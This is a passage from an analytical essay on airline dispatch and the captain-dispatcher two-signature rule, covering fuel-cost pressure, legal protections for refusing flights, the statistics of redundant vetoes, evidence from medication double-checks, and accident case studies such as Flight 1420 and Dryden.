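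The separation is less complete than it sounds. The same circular accepts that a dispatcher's other duties may include assigning aircraft, scheduling crews and customer service, as long as these don't interfere with dispatching. A dispatcher with those duties must personally keep business concerns out of the decision to fly. The standard for airlines is also rather lenient. They must make sure that business decisions "are not made to the exclusion of flight safety", and a manager who considered safety briefly and then gave most weight to the schedule could claim to have met it.

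The circular is also only advice. The FAA calls the circular's models "recommended practices" and one accepted way of complying with the regulations. An inspector can use it to question how an airline is organized. But the circular is about who has authority over a flight, and it has no procedure for cases where a manager who had no part in the release later disciplines the captain or dispatcher.

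### The fuel disputes of 2008

Two years before the circular appeared, the price of oil had led to disputes between several airlines and the people who sign their releases. AP's *Pilots complain airlines restrict fuel to cut cost* (2008) described the two main ones.

On July 7, American Airlines told its dispatchers in a letter that it would monitor how much fuel they approved and could eventually fire those who didn't follow company guidelines. American expected to spend $10 billion on fuel that year, 52 percent more than in 2007, and wrote that carrying unnecessary fuel "adversely affects American's financial success". Union officials responded that safety seemed to have become "a second thought".

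The US Airways pilots' union bought an advertisement in USA Today on July 16 accusing the airline of singling out eight senior captains who had asked for extra fuel and sending them to training sessions as a message to everyone else. The airline told its employees that the eight had been adding fuel "well in excess of the norm".

Both airlines were negotiating contracts with the unions that complained, and both blamed the complaints on the negotiations. "It's not a safety issue; it's a contract issue," American's spokesman said. The timing is a good reason to read the unions' statements skeptically. But nobody denied that American had sent the letter or that US Airways had picked out the eight captains. The two sides disagreed about the airlines' motives and about how these actions would affect the next captain or dispatcher who wanted more fuel.

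American's pilots took the dispatchers' side. In OHS Online's *APA Sides with Dispatchers in Aircraft Fuel Load Dispute*, the president of the Allied Pilots Association, which represented 12,000 American pilots, argued that dispatchers should not face discipline for using their judgment to help the captain choose a fuel load. The union also argued on commercial grounds that flights with less fuel have to divert more often when delayed, and that American's reliability was already poor.

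The union representing US Airways dispatchers sided against the pilots, calling their claims "nothing more than hot air" and insisting that fuel loads were carefully planned, according to Aviation Week's *Other News* (2008). The dispatchers planned those loads, so they were well placed to know, but they also had a reason to take the accusation personally. Their statement is decent evidence that the planned fuel was adequate, but much weaker evidence about whether the captains felt free to add more, since the airline hadn't sent the dispatchers to training.

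An airline is entitled to ask why one captain adds far more fuel than colleagues on the same routes, and training is a mild response. Extra weight also carries some risk. However, the savings per flight are smaller than they look. The AP estimated that carrying another 1,500 pounds of fuel on an Airbus A320 from Washington to Los Angeles would cost about $750, roughly the price of the fuel itself. By the 4-percent-an-hour rule of thumb, the flight would burn only about 300 pounds of it, worth about $150, and land with the rest.

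The way an airline measures its captains can also put pressure on them. One pilot told NASA's confidential reporting system in March 2008 that an airline was ranking its captains by who landed with the least fuel. A ranking like this would keep creating pressure even after every captain had cut out all the waste, because half of them would still be in the bottom half.

The FAA told the AP that it had found no flights with less than the minimum fuel and no cases in which an airline had denied a pilot's request for more. That is reassuring about the requests pilots made, but a captain who has seen eight colleagues sent to training may not make one. The agency considered this kind of pressure outside its job. "We can't dabble in the business policies or the personnel policies of an airline," a spokesman said. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, thought regulators should look into the airlines'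 pressure if it was having a chilling effect on fuel decisions.

### What the Newark review could show

The best evidence about pressure over fuel comes from Newark, where Continental Airlines operated about 70 percent of the flights. After Senator Frank Lautenberg asked why so many arriving pilots were reporting low fuel, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2008) counted 151 low-fuel declarations in 2007, up from 44 in 2005. Seventeen were emergencies, and the other 134 were "minimum fuel" declarations, in which pilots tell controllers that the flight can accept little or no delay.

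Part of the increase may come from more complete record-keeping. The FAA didn't require controllers to record minimum fuel declarations, but in 2007 the Newark tower manager, who had noticed the increase, asked supervisors to make sure controllers recorded them. Emergencies are probably a better guide, since controllers already had to report those. They rose from 6 in 2005 to 24 in 2006 and then fell to 17.

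Continental accounted for 96 of the 151 declarations, or 64 percent, slightly less than its share of the traffic. Two-thirds of all the declarations were on international flights. Pilots on one route, from Barcelona, declared minimum fuel 23 times in 2007. Continental flew Boeing 757s on long routes like this, and strong headwinds left them with little spare fuel even when they departed with full tanks. For those flights, the choice was whether to stop on the way for more fuel.

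In a February 2007 bulletin to its pilots, Continental expressed a "strong desire to reduce the number of 757 fuel stops". In an October bulletin, it warned that pilots who added fuel without thinking it through were cutting into profit sharing "and possibly pension funding". The Inspector General was concerned that such messages might push pilots to carry too little fuel or skip a stop they needed. Continental replied that it had never meant to put efficiency before safety. It described the February bulletin as information about unusual headwinds and the October one as a reminder that too much extra fuel isn't necessarily safer.

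That is a fair point about fuel, but it doesn't explain why the bulletin mentioned pensions. Weight and landing distance are relevant to a pilot deciding whether to add 2,000 pounds of fuel, but retirement income has no bearing on how much the flight needs.

The investigators checked 20 Continental flights on which pilots had declared low fuel. The flights landed with an average of 64 minutes of fuel, and none had less than the 45-minute reserve. This makes widespread illegal flying unlikely, but the sample is small. Even if the investigators chose the flights at random, finding no violations would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in seven. The check also measured only fuel at landing, so a captain who wanted to stop in Canada but kept going because he was worried about the bulletin would have passed if he landed in Newark with 50 minutes of fuel.

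The FAA's oversight was inconsistent. Its inspectors had not investigated 11 of the 12 low-fuel reports that air traffic staff filed in 2007, and some of the staff responsible told the Inspector General that they had never received the reports. One inspector had looked at four Continental emergencies in 2006 and found no violation. But the inspector suspected the airline of using fuel declarations as a "flight planning tool" to reach Newark without diverting, and warned its pilots' office about it.

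A national review followed in July 2009. The FAA's *Special Emphasis Review of Part 121 Air Carrier Fuel Management* (2009) gave the inspectors responsible for each airline 120 days to answer a long questionnaire. It covered the fuel regulations, the guidance airlines gave crews, reports of low fuel and the number of dispatchers, but not discipline. The notice also put minimum-fuel landings at less than 0.002 percent in the latest Newark survey. At that rate, the 151 declarations in 2007 would imply more than seven million arrivals that year, so the agency may have meant 0.2 percent.

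### Reporting a violation

Section 42121 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, in effect since April 2000, gives pilots and dispatchers equal protection that the Mohawk pilots lacked. It forbids an airline to fire or otherwise penalize an employee for giving the airline or the government information about a violation of FAA rules or other federal law on airline safety.

An employee has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The employee has to show that the report was at least part of the reason for the punishment. The airline then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. The department can order the airline to reinstate the employee, with back pay and damages.

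The statute protects people who report violations, but unlike the equivalent laws for truck drivers and railroad workers, it doesn't explicitly mention refusing to work. The Labor Department and the courts must decide when refusing a flight also counts as providing information, so the way a captain or dispatcher phrases an objection can matter a great deal.

If the captain of the Denver flight says only, "I'd like another 2,000 pounds," that is a preference, and the statute probably doesn't cover it. But a captain who says the plan leaves out the 15 minutes of holding that controllers expect is reporting a violation, because section 121.647 requires the airline to consider that holding. The captain doesn't have to be right, as long as the belief is reasonable. A captain who says, "I don't believe this flight is safe, so I can't legally sign," probably falls between these cases, but has a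 good argument that an order to sign anyway would violate section 121.663.

The same distinction would apply to dispatchers at American in 2008. A dispatcher fired after telling a manager that the fuel guidelines left too little for a forecast delay would have had a fairly strong claim, unlike one fired after quietly adding 1,000 pounds of fuel to every flight.

The main weakness is that cases can take years, although the Labor Department is supposed to finish its first investigation within 60 days and can order reinstatement at that point, whether or not the airline asks for a hearing. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, gave managers a written report on safety problems in January 2016, and the airline later sent Petitt for a psychiatric examination. A Labor Department judge ruled in Petitt's favor in December 2020 and awarded $500,000 in damages.

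### Union contracts and the time a remedy takes

A union contract lets an employee challenge discipline without showing that anyone broke a safety rule. The question is usually whether the airline had good enough cause. If the two sides can't settle a grievance, federal labor law sends it to a board that the airline and the union set up together, often with a neutral arbitrator.

A contract may also make promises in the airline's manual enforceable. In the Mohawk case, the union argued in court that the airline had violated its manual by suspending the pilots. The judges refused to consider this argument because the union hadn't raised it with the FAA first, and they doubted that every breach of a manual violates federal rules. The FAA considered such a breach a matter for a contract dispute or a grievance. A captain who wants to refuse flights without penalty is therefore better off if the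 manual or the contract includes that protection, because an arbitrator can then apply it.

This protection depends on having a union. It usually leaves out managers, including the director of operations who shares the decision on charter flights, and it would leave out most people with a veto over an AI release.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
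| The two-signature rule | Keeps the flight on the ground | Anything the airline does to the signer later | At once |
| FAA ban on interfering with crews | Threats against crew members over their duties aboard | Dispatchers, and, on the FAA's 1971 reading, refusals over equipment that may be out of service | After an FAA investigation |
| Advisory Circular 120-101 | Commercial influence on operational control | Discipline after the flight; airlines may comply in other ways | Before a dispute, if the airline has adopted it |
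| Whistleblower statute | Retaliation for reporting a violation | Preferences, and possibly refusals without a stated violation | Months to years |
| Union contract | Discipline without good enough cause | People without a union | Often months, but sooner than the court in the Mohawk case |

Only the two-signature rule works in the 50 minutes before departure, but the slower protections can still affect what a captain does in that time if the captain trusts them. Suppose, using invented odds, that a captain sees a one-in-ten chance of a 15-day unpaid suspension for refusing a flight. The expected cost is 1.5 days' pay. If the captain also expects to win the money back four times out of five, the expected cost drops to 0.3 days' pay. A suspended captain can usually afford to wait for an arbitrator, but one who has lost the job and has a mortgage may not be able to wait four years for a judge.

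Whistleblower complaints and grievances are also easiest to bring when the airline has taken a specific action against a particular person. American's letter could have led dispatchers to approve less fuel without the airline firing anyone, leaving no dismissal for an arbitrator or judge to reverse.

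## How much safety a second veto can add

Even dispatchers and captains who feel free to refuse a flight will sometimes approve one that is unsafe as planned (a wrongful approval) or refuse one that would have been safe (a wrongful refusal). Requiring two approvals should reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful refusals, so the value of the second veto depends on the size of each change.

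Here, "unsafe" describes the plan, judged by what people could have known at the gate. A flight with too little fuel for the expected delays will usually land without trouble, so an airline can't tell from its accident record how often its signers are wrong.

### The arithmetic

Call *d* the chance that the dispatcher approves an unsafe plan, and *c* the chance that the captain does. If the dispatcher decided alone, the chance of a wrongful approval would be *d*. If both must approve, it is

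*d* × (the chance that the captain misses a flaw that the dispatcher has missed)

If the dispatcher and captain make mistakes independently, the captain is no more likely to approve an unsafe plan that the dispatcher has approved than any other unsafe plan, so the chance that both approve an unsafe plan is *d* × *c*.

A second veto can also increase wrongful refusals. If the dispatcher would refuse a fraction *r* of safe plans and the captain a fraction *s*, together they would refuse *r* + *s*, minus the fraction that both would refuse. If their mistakes are independent, the total is *r* + *s* − *rs*.

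In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organizations combine the judgments of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a "polyarchy" any one decision-maker can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also turns down more good ones.

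Suppose airlines propose a million flights, and 1,000 of them are unsafe as planned. Each signer misses 10 percent of the unsafe plans and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the safe ones. (All of these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.)

| Whose approval the flight needs | Unsafe flights that leave | Safe flights held |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's | 100 | 9,990 |
| Both signers', with independent mistakes | 10 | About 19,880 |
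| Both signers', with half of each one's mistakes shared by the other | 50 | About 14,990 |
| Either signer's, with independent mistakes | 190 | About 100 |
| Any two of three signers', with independent mistakes | 28 | About 300 |

If the dispatcher and captain make mistakes independently, the second veto prevents 90 unsafe departures and adds about 9,890 unneeded holds, or about 110 for each unsafe departure prevented. That ratio is high, but many of the holds would end after a phone call and loading another 750 pounds of fuel.

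The fourth row is roughly what an airline gets if a manager can take a refused flight to someone else whose approval is enough. This is less safe than having a single signer whose answer is final.

The majority rule in the last row looks much better than the two-signature rule. It lets 18 more unsafe flights leave but avoids more than 19,000 unneeded holds. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes committees like this one, where the organization can choose how many members must agree. But a majority rule would need a third qualified person for every flight, and the paper mentions the hours committees take up as one of their drawbacks. Two people on the ground could also outvote a captain who thinks the aircraft is unsafe, and the captain would still be expected to fly it.

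The example also shows why refusals get a bad reputation. The captain sees only the plans that the dispatcher has approved, and only about one in 9,900 of those is unsafe. At eight flights a week, a captain would see an unsafe plan about once every 24 years and would wrongly refuse a safe one about four times a year. Only about one refusal in 111 would be correct. An airline that judged captains by whether their refusals were necessary would conclude that they were nearly always wrong to refuse, even though their vetoes were stopping 90 percent of the unsafe flights the dispatcher had approved.

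### Making the same mistake

Independence is a strong assumption because both signers may tend to make the same mistakes, which are called correlated errors. If the captain misses half of the flaws the dispatcher misses, 50 unsafe flights leave instead of 10.

For two signers with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). The 50 flights correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of unsafe departures, from 10 to 19.

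An obvious reason the dispatcher and captain can make the same mistake is that they rely on the same information. If the forecast for Denver is too optimistic, the dispatcher plans too little fuel, and the captain reads the same forecast and agrees. If the load planners supply the wrong weight, both will get the wrong fuel figure however carefully they check the calculation.

Shared software can also stop people from noticing things they would otherwise catch. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events as they happened. The aid failed to announce six events, though the gauges and map still showed them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, and students without it missed 0.18. They knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. Two signers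 who both depend on the same planning software could easily miss the same things, although professionals with hours of experience on a system might do better than students who had just learned it.

People with separate sources will still make some of the same mistakes, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 unsafe plans have subtle flaws that each signer misses 55 percent of the time, and each signer misses only 5 percent of the other 900. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, but about 33 unsafe flights leave instead of 10, even if the two signers never speak and use entirely different information. About 30 of those flights have the subtle flaws. Signers who are good at noticing different things would catch more of them, but putting the signers in different buildings would not help.

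### Relying on the other person

So far we have assumed that each signer is as careful as they would be alone. But a dispatcher who knows the captain will check the plan may look at it less closely, and the captain may assume the dispatcher has already dealt with any problems. Psychologists call this reduced effort in groups social loafing. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that a person's effort in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the rest of it is. If that is right, captains may check least carefully when they work with the best dispatchers.

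In the example, the second signature stops helping if each person's miss rate rises from 10 percent to about 32 percent, because together they would then miss about 10 percent of unsafe flights (0.32 × 0.32), as many as one careful person would. A smaller rise is enough if their errors are correlated. For example, if the captain misses half of what the dispatcher misses, the benefit disappears once the dispatcher's miss rate reaches 20 percent.

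Experiments have produced drops in performance about as large as this rise to 32 percent. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides the clearest example. In its two experiments, participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

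If a signer who normally catches 90 percent of unsafe plans starts catching 25 percent fewer, they catch 67.5 percent and miss 32.5 percent, which is almost exactly the break-even point. The 90 percent is invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that ordinary loafing can be enough to cancel the benefit of a second veto.

The remedy in those experiments was simple. Other participants with partners, who expected individual feedback afterward, monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reported a similar result. People with a partner cross-checked less and missed surprising failures more often, but expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

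Airline signers are probably somewhere between the two groups. Each signs by name and could lose a license, which should make them more careful than an anonymous member of a pair. But the release doesn't record what either of them checked, and if the flight lands safely, they rarely hear about a flaw they missed.

A second experiment in Skitka's report is closer to aviation in its setting but less so in how it divides authority. It compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on simulated flights. The computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

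The partners sat at the same display. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, so the "copilot", who was also doing multiplication problems, could speak up but had no veto. The experiment is therefore more relevant to two pilots in a cockpit than to a captain and a dispatcher who must each approve a plan. With 96 crews, it might also have missed a small benefit.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion without experiments. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) presents a formal model in which more redundancy makes a system less reliable because people leave the work to each other.

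### Double-checking medication

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence. Many require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. Researchers can count medication errors, which are much more common than unsafe airline departures. A 2020 systematic review led by Koyama found 13 studies with usable numbers on double-checking, three of them randomized trials.

The biggest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients in Australia over 46 weeks. Wards switched between single and double checks, and a control ward always double-checked. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29 percent. But the researchers found some types of error only through voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many.

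A later trial followed 5,238 insulin injections given to 266 patients with diabetes. Double checks seemed to reduce errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. The comparison was also unfair because nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked through the records of the other group.

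In the third trial, 43 pairs of nurses worked with a simulated patient, and the researchers planted two errors. With a double check, 33 percent of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent with a single check. All the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent with a single check. This looks encouraging, but the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. The researchers also saw junior nurses defer to senior ones, and a young dispatcher could defer to a captain with 30 years of experience in the same way.

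Koyama's review found little compelling evidence that double checks in hospitals significantly reduce errors. It also raised the question of whether the checks fail because the idea is bad or because nurses rarely do them properly.

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health research center at Macquarie University, thinks hospitals should stop requiring double checks of medication. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. For nearly 70 percent of the doses, hospital policy required two nurses to go through the steps separately. They did this 1 percent of the time. In 93 percent of cases they shared information as they went. One nurse might tell the other what the label was supposed to say, for example. Checks done this way were not associated with fewer errors.

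When a US intensive care unit for children dropped its mandatory double checks, reported errors did not increase over a 40-month study of 4,417 patients. The study would have missed any mistakes that nobody noticed.

Westbrook's team then tested whether a truly independent second check would help. In a simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with such a check. Pairs caught about 78 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for single nurses, although Westbrook stresses that individual nurses were about 10 percent less likely to notice an error when working in pairs. The improvement came from experienced nurses; those with less than five years' experience did no better with a second check.

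A single nurse missed about 34 percent of the errors. By the formula, two nurses would have missed 34 percent of 34 percent, or about 11 percent, if they had been as careful together as alone and had made their mistakes independently. They actually missed 22 percent. The second check removed about a third of the misses instead of two-thirds, which is close to the 29 percent reduction in the 1992 trial. In the airline example, removing a third would reduce the 100 unsafe departures to about 67, which is still a real gain but far from the 10 expected if the checks were independent.

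These numbers don't transfer directly to airlines. A nurse mostly compares a drug, a label and a prescription, and there is usually a right answer. A captain must judge whether 940 pounds of spare fuel is enough for a stormy evening, and two competent people can disagree about that. Nurses also make these checks many times a shift, often standing side by side, while the captain and dispatcher work apart. But a nurse checking a dose that a colleague has prepared is in a very similar position to a captain who receives a finished plan.

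Other industries have even less evidence. *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides's framework for checks in high-hazard industries, notes that people trust two-person checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety organization, still recommends independent double checks for selected high-risk drugs. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* also recommends them, calling them worth the effort if hospitals use them "judiciously and properly". The article also reports that many practitioners think the main purpose of the checks is to share responsibility. This is worrying because people who feel they have shared responsibility are the most likely to put in less effort.

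The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Westbrook would still let nurses ask for a second check when they think they need one. In the children's hospital, among doses that didn't require a double-check, the ones nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. A nurse who asks for a check may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the checks helped. But it suggests that a call from a captain who has a specific doubt may be worth more than a routine signature.

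### Two people and a bribe

To prevent corruption, banks and public offices often require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the rule with a standard laboratory bribery game and found that requiring two people increased corrupt behavior.

The evidence is mixed overall. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student paper by Horten, compares three experiments. Two found more corruption with a second person, and one found less. In the one that found less, the two people were on the side offering the bribe. Adding the second person made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

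This is further from airline work than the medication trials are, because the players know they are doing something wrong and stand to gain from it. A dispatcher and a captain who approve an unsafe flight usually think it is safe. But both may want the flight to leave on time, and one person's willingness to go can reassure the other. The Oakland dispatcher in 1938 agreed to the Medford flight only after a telephone call. Conversation between signers can correct a bad judgment, but it can also spread one, so it probably helps if each reaches an opinion before hearing the other's.

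### Can a second veto reduce safety?

Two careless signers can be worse than one careful one, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argues more broadly that adding safeguards can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked whether adding guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001 might make US nuclear facilities less secure, and he gave three reasons for concern. An added component can cause a failure that brings down the whole system ("common-mode error"), guards can leave the work to each other ("social shirking"), and people who feel safer can take more risks ("overcompensation").

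Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of the three ideas, including common-mode error. They show that the mechanisms can work under the simulation's assumptions, but we would need other evidence to know how often real organizations meet those assumptions.

Common-mode error is probably less dangerous for vetoes than for guards. A disloyal guard has keys and can let attackers in, but a bad dispatcher can't send an unsafe flight without the captain. If everyone else stays as careful as before, adding a person with a veto can increase the number of flights held but not the number of unsafe departures. A second veto can therefore reduce safety only by changing how other people behave.

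Social shirking is the loafing described above. Overcompensation is harder to see because it happens before anyone signs. An airline might schedule tighter connections or cut its standard fuel allowance, reasoning that the captain can always ask for more. Suppose confidence in the second signature doubles unsafe plans from 1,000 to 2,000 per million flights. If the signers share half their misses, 100 unsafe flights leave, the same number as with one signer and 1,000 unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, the number of unsafe plans would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely.

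### Differences that help

A second veto is most useful when the second person can catch what the first is likely to miss. Dispatchers and captains differ in information, location, training and personal stake, and some of these differences help more than others.

How much safety a second veto adds probably depends most on the information its holder has. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, a captain who reads the release and finds it sensible hasn't checked it. They would need to compare, for example, the planned fuel with what an arriving crew has just said about the holding at Denver. The captain can also inspect the aircraft, while the dispatcher sees the weather and traffic over a much larger area. Each may therefore catch flaws that the other can't see, which is more valuable than a second look at the same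 numbers.

Working in different places helps keep the dispatcher's and captain's information separate. It also keeps the dispatcher away from the boarding passengers and the captain away from the airline's network managers, so the same person is less likely to pressure both. But the distance also means that the dispatcher and captain may not talk when they should.

Training is useful if it teaches people to look for different problems. Captains and dispatchers both study weather and regulations, which helps each understand the other's objections but may also give them some of the same blind spots. Training about likely mistakes can also help. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, participants who learned about the errors people typically make with computer aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people that they must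 verify every instruction didn't produce a significant improvement.

The captain is aboard the aircraft and the dispatcher isn't. This gives the captain a strong reason to refuse a dangerous flight, though a captain at the end of a long trip may also badly want to get home. Both motives are weaker for the dispatcher. But the airline pays both of them, and if it criticizes both for delays, it gives them the same reason to approve a doubtful plan.

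Making people formally accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for automation errors, and told some of them they would have to answer for their performance. Telling them this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterward, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Individual feedback has better experimental support. An airline could plant flaws in practice releases, have dispatchers and captains review them separately, and tell each person which ones they missed. The results would also show how many of the dispatchers' misses the captains caught, and the value of the second signature depends on that number.

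## What accidents and other countries' rules show

Airlines don't seem to publish how many dispatcher mistakes their captains catch. Accident reports are the next best evidence, because investigators work out what each person knew and what they told each other, often to the minute. But nobody investigates a flight that a dispatcher rightly refused, so accident reports can show how the two-signature rule fails but not how often it works.

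### Racing a storm to Little Rock

On the evening of June 1, 1999, the crew of American Airlines Flight 1420 was waiting in Dallas to fly to Little Rock, Arkansas. Bad weather had delayed their aircraft, and the pilots' contract limited their working hours, so they had to leave by 11:16 p.m. Shortly before 10 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the first officer called the dispatcher and suggested finding another aircraft or canceling. The airline found one, and the flight left at about 10:40 p.m., more than two hours late.

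The captain and the dispatcher both had reason to expect storms. The flight's paperwork included an airline advisory about scattered thunderstorms along the route and two National Weather Service advisories about severe ones. It also listed Nashville and Dallas as alternate airports.

About 14 minutes after departure, the dispatcher told the crew by text message that the weather might be a factor at Little Rock and suggested that they hurry, if possible, to beat the thunderstorms. The crew acknowledged the message. Half an hour after it was sent, the captain said, "we got to get over there quick." The first officer later told investigators that "there was no discussion of delaying or diverting the landing".

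The storm reached the airport before the plane did. The crew continued the approach despite two windshear alerts and a crosswind above the airline's limit. They landed without extending the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, and ran off the end of the runway. The captain and ten passengers died.

The NTSB blamed the crew for not abandoning the approach and for not making sure the spoilers had extended. It listed fatigue and the stress of trying to land in those conditions among the contributing factors, but not the dispatcher's message. That seems fair, because the captain was in command, could see the lightning and had enough fuel to hold or to reach either alternate.

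The message is still a good example of how two people can come to share a mistake. The dispatcher gave the crew a useful warning but paired it with a plan that worked only if they landed before the storm arrived. A microburst, a violent downdraft, was over the runway less than three minutes after they landed, with gusts of up to 76 knots. Investigators calculated that a delay of less than two minutes could have put the flight into it. The dispatcher could have suggested a point at which to give up and go to Nashville.

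Either the captain or the dispatcher could have vetoed the flight before departure, but neither seems to have thought it necessary. The crew could hardly wait for the storms to pass, since they had only 36 minutes left before their deadline. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-82*, a summary of the accident, also describes their concern about that limit. The first officer had suggested canceling, but apparently because the aircraft was late, not because of the weather.

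### Wind and snow at Traverse City

Pinnacle Airlines Flight 4712 came closer to a refusal. The regional jet was due to fly from Minneapolis to Traverse City, Michigan, on the night of April 11, 2007. The wind at Traverse City might have exceeded the aircraft's 10-knot tailwind limit for landing. According to the NTSB's *Operations* presentation, the airline delayed the flight and nearly canceled it, but let it depart after an updated forecast.

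The wind did ease, but snow was building up on the runway. The airline required the pilots to calculate whether they had enough runway to stop, and they didn't. At 12:43 a.m. the jet ran off the end. None of the 52 people aboard was hurt.

The calculation would have shown that the runway was too short for the conditions, according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun* presentation, and AeroSafety World (2008) concluded that it would have shown the crew they had to divert. The crew had enough time and training to do the calculation, but they had been on duty for 14 hours, and the cockpit recorder picked up yawns and remarks about being tired, according to the NTSB's *Human Performance* presentation. They had listened to the airport's automated weather broadcast only once, 37 minutes before landing, although it updated every minute. The NTSB listed the FAA's rules on pilots' working hours and an airport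 supervisor's ambiguous radio reports about braking as contributing factors.

This was mainly a failure to use information that arrived after departure. The captain and the dispatcher could agree at the gate that the wind would be acceptable, but they couldn't know exactly how slippery the runway would be nearly two hours later. The earlier argument about wind may have made this worse, though this is only a guess. Once the forecast was within the limit, the flight no longer had an obvious problem, and people may have stopped looking for another one.

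If a dispatcher had repeated the landing calculation with the latest runway report, this flight would have had a useful second check, because it wouldn't have depended on two tired pilots. The dispatcher wouldn't have needed a veto to do this, and it would have taken only a phone line to the airport and a few minutes.

Both accidents happened around midnight, after long weather delays and near the end of the crews' permitted hours. By then an airline often has to choose between flying now and canceling. A dispatcher who started work later than the crew may be in a better position to cancel, and isn't waiting to land and get some rest.

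### The hybrid system at Dryden

Canada's best-known accident involving dispatch happened under a system that gave the dispatcher no formal veto. On March 10, 1989, Air Ontario Flight 1363, a Fokker F-28 jet, crashed just after takeoff from Dryden, Ontario, with snow and ice on its wings, killing 24 people. The public inquiry's report (Moshansky, 1992) devoted a chapter to how the airline had dispatched the flight.

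The F-28's auxiliary power unit, a small engine used to start the main ones, was broken. Dryden had no ground equipment to start an F-28, so the crew couldn't shut down the engines there. The airline's dispatchers believed the engines had to be off for de-icing, so freezing rain at Dryden would leave the crew with no good way to clear the wings. As in the Mohawk case, the danger came from a broken part combined with bad weather.

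Two forecasts that morning predicted light freezing rain at Dryden. Both came out before the aircraft left Thunder Bay, its previous stop, where it spent an hour and 20 minutes. Neither of the two dispatchers handling the flight passed them on to the crew or the duty manager. The crew could also have looked them up on a terminal at the airport.

Air Ontario officially used "pilot self-dispatch", in which the captain alone plans and releases a flight. In practice, its dispatchers prepared every release and captains wouldn't leave without one, but only the captain had to accept it. The commission called this a hybrid. Because the captain formally decided alone, the airline avoided the training standards for dispatchers who shared authority, even though its dispatchers did much of the same work.

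The dispatcher who prepared the release had been a ramp worker until ten months earlier. The airline's training was half of a two-week course and about a week beside an experienced colleague, with no exam. At Air Canada, new dispatchers spent four to six weeks in class and about a year working with an experienced dispatcher, and then had to score 80 percent on an exam.

The release contained serious errors. On the day's first leg, the aircraft could weigh at most 61,000 pounds at takeoff. It weighed 37,723 pounds empty and carried 16,000 pounds of fuel, which left 7,277 pounds for passengers, bags and cargo, but the release gave 12,100. The dispatcher had subtracted the minimum fuel instead of the fuel on board, and also seems to have started from a higher takeoff weight.

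Air Ontario's captains knew that releases often contained mistakes, and they usually checked them and called to have the errors corrected. This captain didn't call, so the commission concluded that the crew had probably relied on the release. The commission is probably right. A captain could have noticed the errors and worked out the right figures without calling, but at Thunder Bay the crew ordered the 15,800 pounds of fuel that the release specified, which would have made the aircraft about 3,800 pounds too heavy even with the 55 passengers they expected.

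Then ten extra passengers boarded because another airline had canceled its flight. To keep them on board, the captain had the fuel reduced to 13,000 pounds. By the dispatchers' usual formula, flying straight to Winnipeg with enough fuel for an alternate required 13,000 pounds plus a 30-minute reserve. The crew could therefore no longer legally skip Dryden, and nobody in the operations center had suggested skipping it while it was still legal.

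The commission found that shared authority would have been safer than the hybrid, and that the accident would not have happened if the operations center had decided to skip Dryden. A senior Air Canada dispatcher testified that a competent dispatcher would "in all probability" have done that. The witness represented a union that wanted dispatchers licensed, but Air Ontario's own duty manager gave much the same answer.

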